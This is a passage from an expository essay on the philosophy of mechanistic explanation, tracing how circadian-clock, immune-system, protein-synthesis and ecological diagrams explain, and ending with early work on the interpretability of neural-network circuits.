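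The group's first redrawing therefore has the three binding sites in the middle and the genes and proteins around them. Each oval stands for both a gene and its protein. A dotted line from a site to an oval means the site controls that gene, and a line from an oval to a site means the protein activates or inhibits genes with that site.

The next drawing has no ovals. A single line from one site to another stands for every route between them. For example, the line from the E-box to the RRE includes the route by which CLOCK and BMAL1 suppress genes through REV-ERB. The group then split this simplified network into two smaller patterns of connections, which biologists call motifs.

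| Drawing | What a reader can see | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Genes and proteins | Which molecules the clock contains and what each does | Whether the whole has a simple pattern |
| Binding sites in the middle | Which sites control each gene and which sites its protein affects | The steps between a gene and its protein |
| Binding sites alone | The pattern of activation and repression | Which molecules are involved, how many there are and how long they take |

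### Why the two motifs oscillate

One of Ueda's motifs is delayed negative feedback, in which a protein eventually shuts down its own production. Engineers have long used negative feedback to hold something steady, such as the temperature of a room. They also found that many of these systems kept overshooting the target in both directions, and by the 1920s mathematical analyses had shown that such oscillations could continue indefinitely.

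The other motif is the repressilator, a ring of three elements in which A represses B, B represses C, and C represses A. Suppose that A is on. It turns B off, which lets C come on, and C then turns A off. In the simplest version, each element is on at the next step if its repressor is off now:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off |
| 1 | on | off | on |
| 2 | off | off | on |
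| 3 | off | on | on |
| 4 | off | on | off |
| 5 | on | on | off |
| 6 | on | off | off |

At step 6 the ring is back where it started. A ring of two elements can get stuck, because if A is on and B is off, A keeps B off and nothing turns A off.

In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler designed a repressilator, a circuit of genes that repress one another. Their computer model of it kept oscillating when they chose suitable values for its rates. They then put the genes into *E. coli*, along with a gene for a fluorescent protein, and saw oscillations with a period of several hours.

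Ueda argued that the mammalian clock keeps oscillating because its organization contains both motifs. Bechtel calls this kind of explanation a design principle. According to such a principle, any system organized in a certain way will behave in a certain way, whatever its parts are made of, as long as they meet some minimal conditions. A design principle is as general as the laws in Hempel's model of explanation, but it is a principle of organization, not a law of nature.

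Those minimal conditions matter because Goldbeter's model of the fly clock, a negative feedback loop, stops oscillating if PER breaks down too slowly or too quickly. So the motifs explain why a system with this organization can oscillate, but to explain why a mouse's clock does, someone also has to show that the mouse's rates, which Ueda's last drawing omits, are within the right range.

### What the motifs leave unexplained

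The ring of three goes through the same six steps whether each step lasts one hour or four, so the same drawing fits a six-hour cycle and a 24-hour one. Bechtel points out that Ueda's abstraction therefore makes it harder to explain why a circadian cycle is so slow for a chemical process. The cycle is slow partly because PER and CRY have to pair up before they can enter the nucleus, which takes a long time. The drawing shows only binding sites, so it leaves out this pairing.

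It also can't explain why the clock often survives damage. Mammals have more than one version of some clock proteins, including two of CRY. If researchers disable the gene for one version, the other can compensate by oscillating more strongly, so the motif continues to work. An explanation of this has to show both versions, but it can leave out most of their chemistry. Bechtel says such an explanation needs an intermediate level of abstraction.

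Leaving the proteins out of a diagram of the circadian clock helps a reader see why the clock keeps oscillating, but the reader then cannot see why the cycle takes a day or why the clock survives the loss of a gene. Whether the omission is acceptable depends on which of these facts the diagram is supposed to explain.

### Explaining without a mechanism

Bechtel's other example is an explanation that omits the mechanism entirely. The biologist Arthur Winfree published it in 1970, when nobody knew how any circadian clock worked.

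In many experiments, a pulse of light had shifted an animal's clock slightly earlier or later. Winfree found that longer pulses instead reset fruit flies' clocks to roughly the same time, whatever time the clocks had reached before.

If we give a short pulse at every hour of the fly's day in turn and mark each new time on a clock face, the marks go once around the face, because the new times are close to the old ones. With long pulses, the marks all stay near the same hour. They move a little later and a little earlier, then return to where they started without going around the face.

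As the pulse gets gradually longer, the number of trips around the face changes from one to zero. A whole number can't change gradually, so small changes in the pulse can't always make small changes in the new time. There must be a pulse of a particular length, at a particular time, that leaves the clock with no definite new time. Winfree called this a singularity. He also illustrated the argument with two lines on a doughnut shape, one that passes through the hole and one that doesn't. Nobody can turn one line into the other without cutting it.

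Winfree then looked for the singularity. Constant light stops the flies' clocks and darkness restarts them, so he could set the clocks by moving pupae into darkness at known times. He later exposed the pupae to light for various periods and recorded when the adult flies emerged. He calculated from the results that the singularity should occur with 50 seconds of light, 6.8 hours after the start of darkness. In 44 further experiments close to that point, the daily peaks of emergence broadened or disappeared.

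Winfree concluded that the clocks had essentially stopped. However, each fly emerges only once, so the clocks might instead have been running out of step with one another. In either case the population had lost its rhythm, as he had predicted.

Bechtel argues that Winfree explained why there has to be a singularity, and that learning the mechanism would not replace his explanation. It would answer the different question of how the light stops the clock proteins from oscillating. Philosophers who think only causes or mechanisms explain would say Winfree had only made a successful prediction, like someone who works out a flagpole's height from its shadow. Bechtel replies that an explanation answers a question about why something happens, and that Winfree answered such a question.

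This seems right for the question Winfree asked, because the geometry already makes the singularity inevitable and no detail about PER could make it more so. But his argument starts from the fact that flies respond differently to short and long pulses, and biologists still need a mechanism to explain that.

### When only the connections matter

Other explanations use real parts but leave out almost everything about what the parts do. *Bowtie Structures, Pathway Diagrams, and Topological Explanation* (Jones, 2014) discusses one from immunology. HIV destroys white blood cells called CD4+ T cells, and people who lose enough of them eventually lose the protection of their immune system. Chronic infection with another virus, Epstein-Barr, may do something similar. In 2006 Hiroaki Kitano and Kanae Oda asked why the immune system is so vulnerable to the loss of this one type of cell.

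Their answer was that signals from many sources converge on CD4+ T cells, which then set off many different responses. On the page, this looks like a bow tie with the T cells as the knot. Jones uses a much simpler diagram with the same shape:

```
D → E ↘     ↗ R
        N
F → G ↗     ↘ S → T
```

Every route from left to right goes through N, so a reader who covers N with a finger can see that nothing on the left can reach anything on the right. A list of the connections, such as "D to E, E to N", contains the same information and uses about as many symbols. But Jones argues that the diagram makes it easier to see what would happen if a part were missing.

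He sets out Kitano and Oda's explanation as a deduction:

1. The immune system has a bow-tie structure.
2. CD4+ T cells are at its core.
3. Nothing else in the core can replace them.
4. Any system with a bow-tie structure is vulnerable to attacks on the irreplaceable parts of its core.
5. Therefore the immune system is vulnerable to attacks on CD4+ T cells.

Following the philosopher Philippe Huneman, Jones calls this a topological explanation, because it depends on properties that stretching or bending the diagram doesn't change. He says it does not appeal to the operation of a mechanism. It doesn't appeal to a law of nature either, since he considers the fourth step a mathematical truth about bow ties.

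The diagram can leave out how cells send signals, but not the connections between them. If G also affected S directly in the simple diagram, removing N would still leave the route F→G→S→T, and the argument would fail. Jones kept only the cells and the relations between them from Kitano and Oda's diagram. That was harmless for this argument only if nothing he removed provided a route around the T cells.

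A mechanist could reasonably call this a very abstract mechanistic explanation, because the conclusion depends on which cells affect which others. It is unusual in that the conclusion would be the same whatever activities the arrows stood for.

### Where the philosophers disagree

Critics say the mechanists' account implies that adding details about a mechanism always improves an explanation. If so, the account does not fit science, because scientists usually leave details out. *Beate Krickel and Matej Kohár on the Completeness of Mechanistic Explanation* (2019), a Brains Blog abstract for an online talk, reports Carl Craver and David Kaplan's reply that only relevant details improve an explanation. For Craver and Kaplan, which details are relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained, which they treat as a contrast between one outcome and another.

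For example, someone might ask why one of Konopka and Benzer's mutant flies had a 19-hour cycle instead of a normal one. The mutation in *per* is relevant to that difference, but the many steps that work the same way in both kinds of fly are not. Those steps would be relevant to why flies have a rhythm at all.

Others have gone further than saying that explanations may omit irrelevant details:

- Arnon Levy and Bechtel argued in 2013 that by ignoring the details of a mechanism, researchers can reveal the organization responsible for a phenomenon. On this view, an abstract pattern of connections can itself explain.
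- Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out, because abstraction helps to identify which parts and which organization produce a general phenomenon.
- Robert Batterman and Collin Rice hold that some models explain by showing why the details do not matter. For the clock, that might mean showing that the rhythm would continue with different proteins or somewhat different rates.

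All of these philosophers can accept Ueda's last drawing. They differ on whether restoring every gene and protein to it would make it a better explanation of why the clock keeps oscillating.

If scientists omit details only for convenience, then restoring them to a diagram of an oscillation should make it a better explanation, even if hardly anyone could read it. Craver comes close to this view in places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies that more details are always better, and says that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to shorten it. But it is odd to call an explanation ideal if nobody should ever give it. Levy and Bechtel can say that the restored details don't improve the explanation, because the pattern in the original diagram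 already explains the oscillation. Batterman and Rice would also want a demonstration that the missing details make no difference, which a drawing of the pattern doesn't provide by itself.

Craver and Kaplan emphasize relevance, which puts them closer to Levy and Bechtel than their critics suggest. A drawing with the omitted details restored would be more useful because it would help answer other questions, such as why the cycle takes 24 hours. This may be why people are tempted to think the fuller drawing explains everything better.

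Some of the remaining dispute is about the word "mechanistic". Jones denies that the bow-tie explanation is mechanistic, while others would count it as an abstract description of a mechanism. Either way, the diagram has to include the same things. The disagreement over Winfree is more substantial, because he argues without mentioning any parts. Anyone who accepts his argument as an explanation has to give up the claim that only causes and mechanisms explain, as Bechtel does.

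### Which causes, which parts and which level?

The advice to include the relevant details in a diagram is not much help unless we can tell which details are relevant. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that mechanists have not told us this. In her view, their accounts of explanation have not got beyond the slogan that "some explanations show how things work".

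She illustrates the problem with four models of how a nerve cell that receives neurotransmitter comes to release its own:

- The textbook model has neurotransmitter opening channels in the cell's membrane, so that sodium enters. The change in voltage opens more channels along the cell until calcium enters at the far end, where small sacs of neurotransmitter then fuse with the membrane and empty.
- The vibration model mentions a slight shaking of the membrane that we are to suppose always accompanies the arrival of neurotransmitter but has no effect on its release. The model treats the shaking as a step in the process.
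- The quarters model divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- The atomic model describes every atom and how it moves.

All four models accurately describe regular changes in organized parts and connect what the cell receives to what it releases. Someone could draw at least the first three with boxes and arrows. Yet only the textbook model seems to be a good explanation. Franklin-Hall says the vibration model makes a causation error, the quarters model a carving error, and the atomic model a zooming error.

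Mechanists have standards meant to exclude these models. They say an explanation should describe causes, divide a system "at its joints" and use the right level. But Franklin-Hall considers these standards promissory notes, because mechanists have not explained in enough detail how to use them to separate good models from bad ones.

The problem of causes seems the easiest to solve. Many mechanists borrow James Woodward's account, in which a relation is causal if someone could in principle use it for manipulation and control. If experimenters stopped the membrane from shaking, the cell would still release neurotransmitter, so the shaking is not a cause of the release. Mechanists can use this test without developing their own theory of causation.

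The quarters model is harder to exclude because it passes the same test. Disabling the second quarter of the cell stops the signal. The atomic model also passes, since moving enough atoms would stop the signal too.

The best reply to Franklin-Hall builds on Craver and Kaplan's idea of contrasts. We should first say which changes an explanation has to account for, and then use the coarsest parts that distinguish the changes that make a difference. Suppose we want to know what happens when a toxin blocks the sodium channels. The quarters model can't help, because it has no channels. The atomic model can, but it also distinguishes countless arrangements of atoms that make no difference to the release. The textbook model includes the channels but leaves out most of what their atoms are doing.

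This reply works only if someone has already chosen the questions. If we only want to know whether the cell releases neurotransmitter when it receives some, the quarters model is good enough, and so is a single box labelled "neuron". So Franklin-Hall is right that the mechanism alone does not determine what belongs in its explanation. A mechanist can accept this and say that people's questions determine the rest, but then dividing a mechanism "at its joints" no longer means dividing it in a way that nature alone determines.

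Krickel and Kohár see a similar gap. According to the Brains Blog, they think Craver and Kaplan's approach leaves unclear how to determine relevance when the phenomenon is a contrast, and they propose their own answer. They also discuss a "vertical" version of the objection about details, presumably the worry that if a channel is relevant, its parts must be relevant too, and so must their parts. Choosing the coarsest adequate parts would stop the regress in many cases. If two channels respond to voltage in the same way, a difference between their atoms doesn't affect the signal.

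### A rule for judging omissions

These examples suggest a rule for what a diagram can leave out. The author first states, as a contrast, what the diagram is supposed to explain, and then the range of changes the explanation has to cover. If changing something within that range could not change the outcome, the author can leave it out, which will probably make the diagram easier to follow. If it could, the diagram has to show either that thing or its effect.

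A diagram can often leave out the steps of a process and show only their effect. In the toy model of a protein that shuts down its own production, the label "6 hours" next to the line can replace all the steps that cause the delay if the diagram is meant to explain why the protein's level swings so widely. If it is meant to explain how a mutation could change the delay, it has to show the steps, because the reader needs to know which one the mutation affects.

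The rule also explains why an omission can ruin one diagram and be harmless in another. Leaving out a chemical that carries a signal between two immune cells doesn't affect the bow-tie argument, as long as the diagram still shows that one cell affects the other, but leaving out a connection that bypasses the T cells does affect it. Stricker's group needed to include protein folding, or at least the time it takes, because a change in that delay could determine whether the clock oscillated.

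The rule is easy to apply to these cases now that biologists know what the omitted parts do. When they don't know, they can change an omitted part and see what happens, provided somebody has thought of it.

The rule is weakest when a system has backups. Disabling either version of CRY has little effect on the clock because the other version can compensate. Someone who tests the two versions separately could wrongly conclude that a diagram can leave out both. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to test omitted parts in combination. With only 20 omitted parts, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all, so researchers have to guess which ones are worth testing.

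## What makes a diagram explain how something actually works

A diagram can show every step a reader needs and still be wrong, or it can be accurate but leave out a step. Machamer and colleagues compare two early drawings of protein synthesis that show these faults. Zamecnik's, from 1953, was accurate but had no step that put the amino acids in order. Watson's, from 1954, included such a step, but cells don't order amino acids that way.

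### Holes in RNA

Zamecnik was a biochemist, and his drawing shows how energy and materials move. It shows amino acids being joined in the microsomes, which biologists later identified as ribosomes with other cell material attached. Biochemists knew that microsomes contain RNA, but the drawing doesn't show it.

Watson adapted his idea of shaped holes for amino acids from the physicist George Gamow, who had put the holes in the DNA double helix. Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA and not directly on DNA, so he moved the holes to RNA, where the surrounding bases would give each hole its shape. This could have provided enough shapes for the 20 kinds of amino acid. With four kinds of base, two bases could give a hole only 16 different shapes, but three could give it 64.

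A reader can easily imagine the mechanism in this drawing at work, and it produces the right result, because a different order of bases leads to a different protein. Biologists could also test it. If the holes are in ribosomal RNA, species with different proteins should have different ribosomal RNA, but Belozersky and Spirin found that it hardly differs between species.

Their finding counts only against holes in that particular RNA. Watson could have moved the holes again, to some rarer RNA that did vary. Messenger RNA does vary, but amino acids don't fit into holes in it. Crick had reasoned that bases are well suited to forming hydrogen bonds with one another, so he proposed that each amino acid arrives attached to a carrier, now called transfer RNA. The carrier's bases pair with matching bases in the messenger RNA, and the ribosome holds everything in position while the amino acids bond.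 Since the ribosome does not determine the order of the amino acids, ribosomes in different species can have similar RNA and still make different proteins.

Much of Zamecnik's drawing survived, including the energy supply and the place where proteins form. He later compared the two lines of research to teams building a railway from opposite ends.

### Possible, plausible and actual mechanisms

Machamer and colleagues distinguish accounts of how something possibly, plausibly or actually works. Watson's holes were a possible mechanism because they could have ordered the amino acids, and in 1954 they were also plausible because they fitted the evidence that RNA was involved. But they were never the actual mechanism. The drawing looked the same after 1958 as before, so a reader can't tell from it alone which kind of account it gives.

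Even so, Machamer and colleagues say that the holes made protein synthesis intelligible. They consider an account intelligible if it shows how parts and activities that a field accepts could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they do. Their second example is an old theory that nerves carry signals by vibrating internally.

Intelligibility is valuable in research. Watson's drawing, unlike Zamecnik's, gave biologists a definite proposal about order to test. But being intelligible isn't enough for a diagram to explain how cells make proteins. Two incompatible accounts can both be intelligible, as can two rival circuits for the same behaviour of a neural network, and at most one of each pair is correct. A false account also misleads anyone who acts on it. A chemist who took Watson's drawing literally might try to change a protein by reshaping a hole that doesn't exist.

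Machamer and colleagues write that to explain a phenomenon is "to explain how it was produced". By this standard, Watson's drawing explained only how cells might make proteins, because no protein has ever formed in the way he drew.

### Does the mechanism explain, or the drawing?

Philosophers disagree about whether a false diagram is an explanation, partly because they disagree about what an explanation is. Wesley Salmon held that the mechanism in the world explains the phenomenon, and Craver defends a version of this "ontic" view. For Craver, the pairing of bases in cells explains the order of amino acids, and did so before there were biologists. In his view, people use diagrams to convey that explanation, and they can do it well or badly.

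Bechtel and Abrahamsen defend an "epistemic" view. They agree that mechanisms are real systems in nature and that a correct model describes them accurately. But they regard explaining as a cognitive activity, which people carry out with representations such as diagrams, sentences and equations. They give two reasons. An incorrect explanation appeals to a mechanism that doesn't exist, so the explanation must be a representation. And many mechanisms worked for ages before scientists discovered them and used them to explain anything.

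Neither reason settles the dispute, because "explain" has two senses. An electrician explains a power outage by describing what caused it, but we also say that the cause itself, such as a blown fuse, explains the outage. In this second sense, Craver can say that the fuse explained the outage before the electrician arrived. He can also accept that Watson offered an explanation in the first sense and deny that he found one in the second.

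In 2013 Phyllis Illari proposed joining the two views, arguing that a good mechanistic explanation has to meet both ontic and epistemic standards and that neither kind is more fundamental. The explanation has to describe the real causal structure that produces the phenomenon, in a form that people can understand and use. She also argued that Craver and Bechtel would both accept this.

The choice affects how we describe a diagram's faults:

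| Diagram | Ontic view | Epistemic view | Illari's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson's drawing of the holes | Conveys no real explanation of the order | Gives an explanation, but an incorrect one | Understandable but inaccurate |
| An accurate drawing that nobody can follow | Conveys a real explanation badly | Doesn't yet explain anything to anyone | Accurate but not understandable |

All three views lead to the same repairs, since each requires a diagram to be accurate and usable. They differ over whether an unreadable diagram is a flawed explanation or only a poorly communicated one. Illari's proposal is the most useful for judging diagrams because it separates inaccuracy from unreadability. Making Watson's drawing clearer would not have made it more accurate, and a biologist can find a diagram easy to follow even if cells don't work that way.

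### What has to correspond to what

In 2011 Kaplan and Craver set out a minimum standard of accuracy for explanatory models in neuroscience, which they called the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. The variables in a model must correspond to the parts, activities and organization of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables must correspond to its causal relations. The requirement also applies naturally to diagrams. A symbol should stand for something in the mechanism, and an arrow from one symbol to another should mean that the first thing affects the second.

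The requirement is meant to exclude models that only redescribe the phenomenon. Siegel and Craver give the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means it makes people sleep. They compare this with the claim that the hippocampus, a region of the brain, encodes memories because it has the function of encoding memories. Someone could draw the second claim as a box labelled "memory encoder", with an arrow in from an experience and an arrow out to a memory. The diagram would show the input and output, but not how the hippocampus turns one into the other.

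Whether a model merely redescribes something depends on the question it is used to answer. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If Anna's balloon popped while she was heating it with a hair dryer, the law helps to explain why, because raising the temperature made the gas expand. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact more precisely. Explaining that fact requires an account of the gas's molecules. Siegel and Craver call the first kind of explanation etiological, because it gives an event's earlier causes, and the second constitutive, because it describes the mechanism underlying a phenomenon. The mapping requirement applies only to constitutive explanations.

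According to Siegel and Craver, the requirement is that a model reveal some details of the mechanism, but not necessarily all of them. It doesn't imply that a model with more details explains more. The requirement is therefore easy to satisfy. Even Watson's drawing has some elements that correspond to real ones, since cells use RNA to make proteins, and the order of bases in an RNA determines the order of amino acids.

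So we should apply the requirement to the parts of a diagram that answer a particular question. Watson's drawing gets a good deal right about why changing a gene changes a protein. But it uses a hole to explain what puts each amino acid in its place, and nothing in the cell corresponds to that hole.

Even if every line in a diagram corresponds to a causal relation, the diagram as a whole can give the wrong account of the phenomenon. For example, the feedback loop in the 2000 diagram of the cyanobacterial clock exists, but it doesn't generate the rhythm. To find this out, biologists had to remove the genes and see whether the rhythm stopped.

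### Can a drawing be true?

In *The Truth in Pictures* (2005), Perini defends the view that a diagram is true if its elements correspond to the mechanism in the right way. Scientists use figures as parts of their arguments, and logicians assess an argument by asking whether its premises are true and whether they guarantee the conclusion or at least make it likely. She reasons that if a figure is a genuine part of an argument, it must be something that can be true or false.

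To show that figures have this capacity, Perini draws on the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. Each figure in a system needs a name and a statement of the fact it represents, and the figure is true if and only if the statement holds. For example, one drawing of the ATP-making enzyme shows three loose arcs becoming three tight ones. The drawing is true if and only if the subunits really change that way, so it is false if the binding-change model is right.

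Goodwin (2008), in *Visual Representations in Science*, argues that figures can contribute to arguments and explanations without being true or false. He bases this on structural formulas, the drawings organic chemists use to show how atoms are connected. He thinks chemists treat these drawings as models, which they inspect and reason about much as they would a ball-and-stick model.

He illustrates it with an early success of conformational analysis, the study of the shapes a molecule can take as parts of it rotate around their bonds. A typical problem in the field concerns 1,3-dimethylcyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms with two small side groups. Both groups are on the same side of the ring in the cis version and on opposite sides in the trans version. Chemists who relied on simple drawings of the ring matched the two measured boiling points to the wrong versions.

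The ring is actually bent, somewhat like a reclining chair. A chemist who draws it that way can see that both groups in the cis version can point outwards, where they have plenty of room. In the trans version, one of them always sticks up or down, close to some hydrogen atoms. This puts the trans version under more strain, and chemists could use this difference to assign the boiling points correctly.

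Someone who thinks of drawings as models would say the simple drawing is good enough for telling the two compounds apart but poor for comparing how crowded they are, which doesn't make it false.

In *Truth-bearers or Truth-makers?* (2012), Perini describes the alternative to her view as treating a figure as an object that can make statements true or false but is not itself true or false. She examines what was then the most recent and extended defence of that position, and argues that its case study does not support it. A similar reply might apply to the bent ring. A chemist who uses the drawing to explain a boiling point seems to be making a claim with it, because she is committed to the molecule having that shape and would have to withdraw the explanation if the ring turned out to be flat.

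Meynell (2013), in *Parsing pictures*, questions both Perini's requirement of truth and her theory of how figures get their content. On truth, she notes that many philosophers think of scientific theories as models and judge models by standards other than truth, such as whether they are similar to their targets in the relevant respects or "true enough". If scientists can reason well with such models, figures don't have to be true to be useful in reasoning.

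Meynell's second criticism is of Perini's reliance on Goodman, who held that a picture represents things only by convention, as a word does. Perini gives resemblance some role, but conventions still determine which resemblances count. Meynell objects that macaques and pigeons can recognize things in pictures, and it makes little sense to say that pigeons follow pictorial conventions. Perini's method of translation is also hard to apply to electron micrographs, because nobody can measure their shades of grey precisely enough to identify each one as an exact character. Yet micrographs are among the most important pictures biologists use as evidence.

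Meynell prefers an analysis by John Willats, who studied how marks on a surface produce the appearance of a scene. His analysis starts from how pictures preserve spatial relations. A perspective drawing makes distant objects smaller, while some technical drawings keep true sizes and lose the appearance of depth. A subway map preserves the order of the stations and where lines cross, but not the distances.

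These objections are less damaging to Perini's account of mechanism diagrams than to her account of pictures in general. Meynell allows that Perini's account may suit "visual languages", which include diagrams with separate, identifiable symbols. She would add Willats's analysis where a diagram's layout matches that of the real thing. The membrane around the nucleus in a diagram of a circadian clock is probably one such case.

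For mechanism diagrams, the dispute over truth also matters less in practice than it might seem. If one arrow in a ten-arrow diagram is wrong, the diagram is false when treated as one long claim, but accurate in nine respects out of ten when treated as a model. Either way, biologists need to know which arrow is wrong. Goodwin's later paper, *Visual Representations of Structure and the Dynamics of Scientific Modeling* (2012), argues that philosophers should study how models change in response to experiments, not only how they represent the world at one time.

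### Changing the part and changing the whole

Researchers usually have to intervene in a mechanism to find out whether an arrow in its diagram is right. If altering a part changes the result, the part matters, but it may not belong in the diagram. For example, stopping people's hearts would stop them from learning a list of words, but nobody would include the heart in a diagram of how the brain forms memories.

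In 2007 Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon. It does if researchers can change the phenomenon by changing the part, and can also change the part by changing the phenomenon. For example, damage to the hippocampus makes people much worse at remembering new words, and activity in the hippocampus changes when researchers ask people to learn words. The test excludes the heart because, although changing the heart can change how well people remember words, it beats in much the same way whether or not someone is learning a list.

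Blood flow in the brain changes when people do a task, so a researcher who only observed people during the task might add every change they saw to the diagram. Some of these changes could be side effects, and altering them would make no difference to how well people did the task.

The main objection concerns what it means to intervene on the phenomenon. Craver borrows the idea of an ideal intervention from Woodward. Scholl (2016) explains in *Spot the difference* that such an intervention on a cause must not change the effect by any route that bypasses the cause. In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that no intervention can meet this condition when the supposed cause is a whole mechanism's behaviour and the effect is a change in one of its parts. The behaviour consists of what the parts do, so whatever changes the behaviour must also change some of the parts directly.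 They called such interventions "fat-handed" because each one changes several things at once.

A pulse of light shifts a fly's circadian rhythm and also changes the proteins in its circadian clock. The light can shift the rhythm only by changing something in the clock, so the rhythm doesn't shift first and the proteins afterwards.

In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich replied by describing these experiments differently. When researchers ask people to learn a list, they intervene on the conditions that start the process, not on the process as a whole, and observe that the hippocampus responds. In the other kind of experiment, they intervene on the hippocampus and observe that memory suffers. Together the experiments show that activity in the hippocampus lies on a causal path from seeing the words to remembering them. Each step requires only ordinary causation from earlier to later events,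 so the objection no longer applies.

This seems right, and it also better describes what researchers do in the laboratory. It works best for mechanisms with a clear beginning and end. A clock that keeps running in darkness has neither, so researchers must choose an earlier state as the beginning and a later one as the end. Either version of the test is less reliable when a part has a backup, such as the second form of the clock protein CRY, because disabling a working part may then have little effect.

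### Figures that show what made the difference

Researchers often publish the results of interventions as figures, and Scholl examines how these figures support causal claims. Many of the figures show two cases side by side, differing in one respect, so that readers can see the effect of that difference.

His first example comes from a 1985 study of slime mould by Thomas Crowley and colleagues. Slime mould grows as single cells while it has food. When it starves, the cells stream together into a larger body, a process that involves a family of genes called discoidin I. Crowley's group gave some cells a small piece of DNA from which they made "antisense" RNA, which can pair with the messenger RNA from one of those genes. The main figure has three panels:

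| Messenger RNA measured | Control cells | Cells with antisense RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Discoidin I | present | almost none |
| A second gene the researchers had added | present | present |
| Actin, a common structural protein | present | present |

The first row shows the antisense RNA's effect, which the researchers estimated as at least a 20-fold drop. The other two rows show that the antisense RNA did not destroy messenger RNA in general. Like mutants with faulty discoidin I genes, the treated cells also failed to stream together normally. In Craver's terms, the experiment covers one half of mutual manipulability, because changing a part changed the behaviour of the whole. Testing the other half would mean starving normal cells and checking whether their discoidin I RNA changes.

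Researchers at the time thought that antisense RNA worked by pairing with messenger RNA, which would either block translation or lead the cell to destroy the pair, but the method was unreliable. In 1998 Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues found that double-stranded RNA worked much better in worms. Their worms made a green fluorescent protein in both the nucleus and the mitochondria. RNA that targeted both forms removed nearly all the green, while RNA that targeted only the nuclear form left the mitochondria glowing.

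A few molecules of the double-stranded RNA were enough for a strong effect, so they could not have worked by pairing one to one with messenger RNA. Two years later, another group found that double-stranded RNA activates an enzyme that uses pieces of it as guides to find and cut matching messenger RNA. A simple diagram of the 1998 result would have shown a line from the double-stranded RNA to the messenger RNA, meaning "reduces". The contrasts in the figure supported that line, although nobody yet knew which activity it stood for.

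The contrasts can also show whether a possible mechanism is the actual one, as in Scholl's example from ecology. In the 1920s Vito Volterra wrote a model of a prey species and a predator:

dN₁/dt = (ε₁ − γ₁ × N₂) × N₁

dN₂/dt = (−ε₂ + γ₂ × N₁) × N₂

N₁ is the number of prey and N₂ the number of predators. Without predators the prey multiply at rate ε₁, and without prey the predators die off at rate ε₂. The term with γ₁ represents the harm that predators do to the prey, and the term with γ₂ represents the benefit that predators get from eating them. With suitable values, both populations rise and fall repeatedly, as some populations do in nature.

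The biologist Georgii Gause saw that this match did not prove the model right, because changes in climate could cause similar cycles. In the 1930s he tested the model with two single-celled species in a controlled laboratory culture and summarized the results in a three-panel figure. With only predators and prey in a uniform culture, the predators ate all the prey and then starved, so there was no cycle. When he added sediment where prey could hide, results varied, but in the case he drew, the predators died out and the prey recovered. When he regularly added a few of each species, their numbers rose and fell repeatedly.

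Gause traced the failure of Volterra's model to one term, which assumes that predators become fewer as prey become scarce, giving the prey a chance to recover. His predators instead kept dividing into smaller individuals, which went on catching prey until none were left. Volterra's account was therefore possible but did not describe this culture. One of Gause's later experiments did reproduce Volterra's cycles, so the same model can fail for one system and work for another.

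Scholl points out that figures like these are often the evidence as well as a way to communicate it. Gause reports most of his population counts only in graphs. A written description of Crowley's panels could be accurate, but readers would have to take the author's word for what was on the film. Scholl does not see this as a challenge to Perini, because a figure can both make a claim and be evidence for one.

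Researchers can also find informative contrasts without intervening. In 1954 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study of smoking and death among British doctors. They compared the deaths in each group of smokers with the number expected if smoking made no difference. Among the heaviest smokers, 13 died from lung cancer, compared with an expected 7.3. Of the separate graphs for other diseases, only the one for coronary thrombosis showed a similar trend, and it was weaker. Because Doll and Hill had recorded the doctors' smoking habits before the deaths, they could rule out that lung cancer made people smoke more.

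This is good evidence for an arrow from smoking to lung cancer, though an experiment would provide stronger evidence. A doctor could use a diagram with only that arrow to advise patients to stop smoking. But the diagram would not show what smoke does to the lungs, and Doll and Hill's data could not have shown this either.

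## Whether neural networks have parts and activities to draw

Researchers can look up every weight in a trained neural network, record every calculation and repeat any experiment exactly, yet they often can't say how the network produces a particular behaviour. To draw a diagram of the mechanism, they need to find parts that do identifiable things, and philosophers disagree about what those parts would be.

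### A complete record of the arithmetic

A tiny invented network shows why knowing the weights isn't enough. It has two inputs, a and b, each of which is either 0 or 1:

first unit = a + b

second unit = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

output = first unit − 2 × second unit

If both inputs are 1, the first unit is 2, the second is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. These steps prove that the network outputs 0 for this input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a record of such steps the "straightforward explanation" and point out that one exists for every network and every input. They don't think it is a good explanation, because it is long and teaches people very little.

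A more helpful description is that the network detects whether exactly one input is on. The first unit counts the inputs that are on. The second responds only when both are on, and then cancels the count. This description covers all four input combinations. A network with 20 such inputs would need more than a million records, but a description of its parts might still be short.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body but would still have to work out which ones make up the circadian clock. Neural networks are mathematical objects, but people who want to understand them have to form and test hypotheses, as biologists do.

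### The comparison with cell biology

Interpretability researchers made the comparison with biology themselves. In *Zoom In*, an essay from 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, proposed a "cellular biology of deep learning". They noted that microscopes had attracted little scientific interest for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. They hoped that pictures of what individual neurons respond to would have a similar effect. (A neuron here is one of the network's simple units.)

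"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" models its three main claims on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells. It claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It calls all three claims speculative and points out that one of Schwann's, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong.

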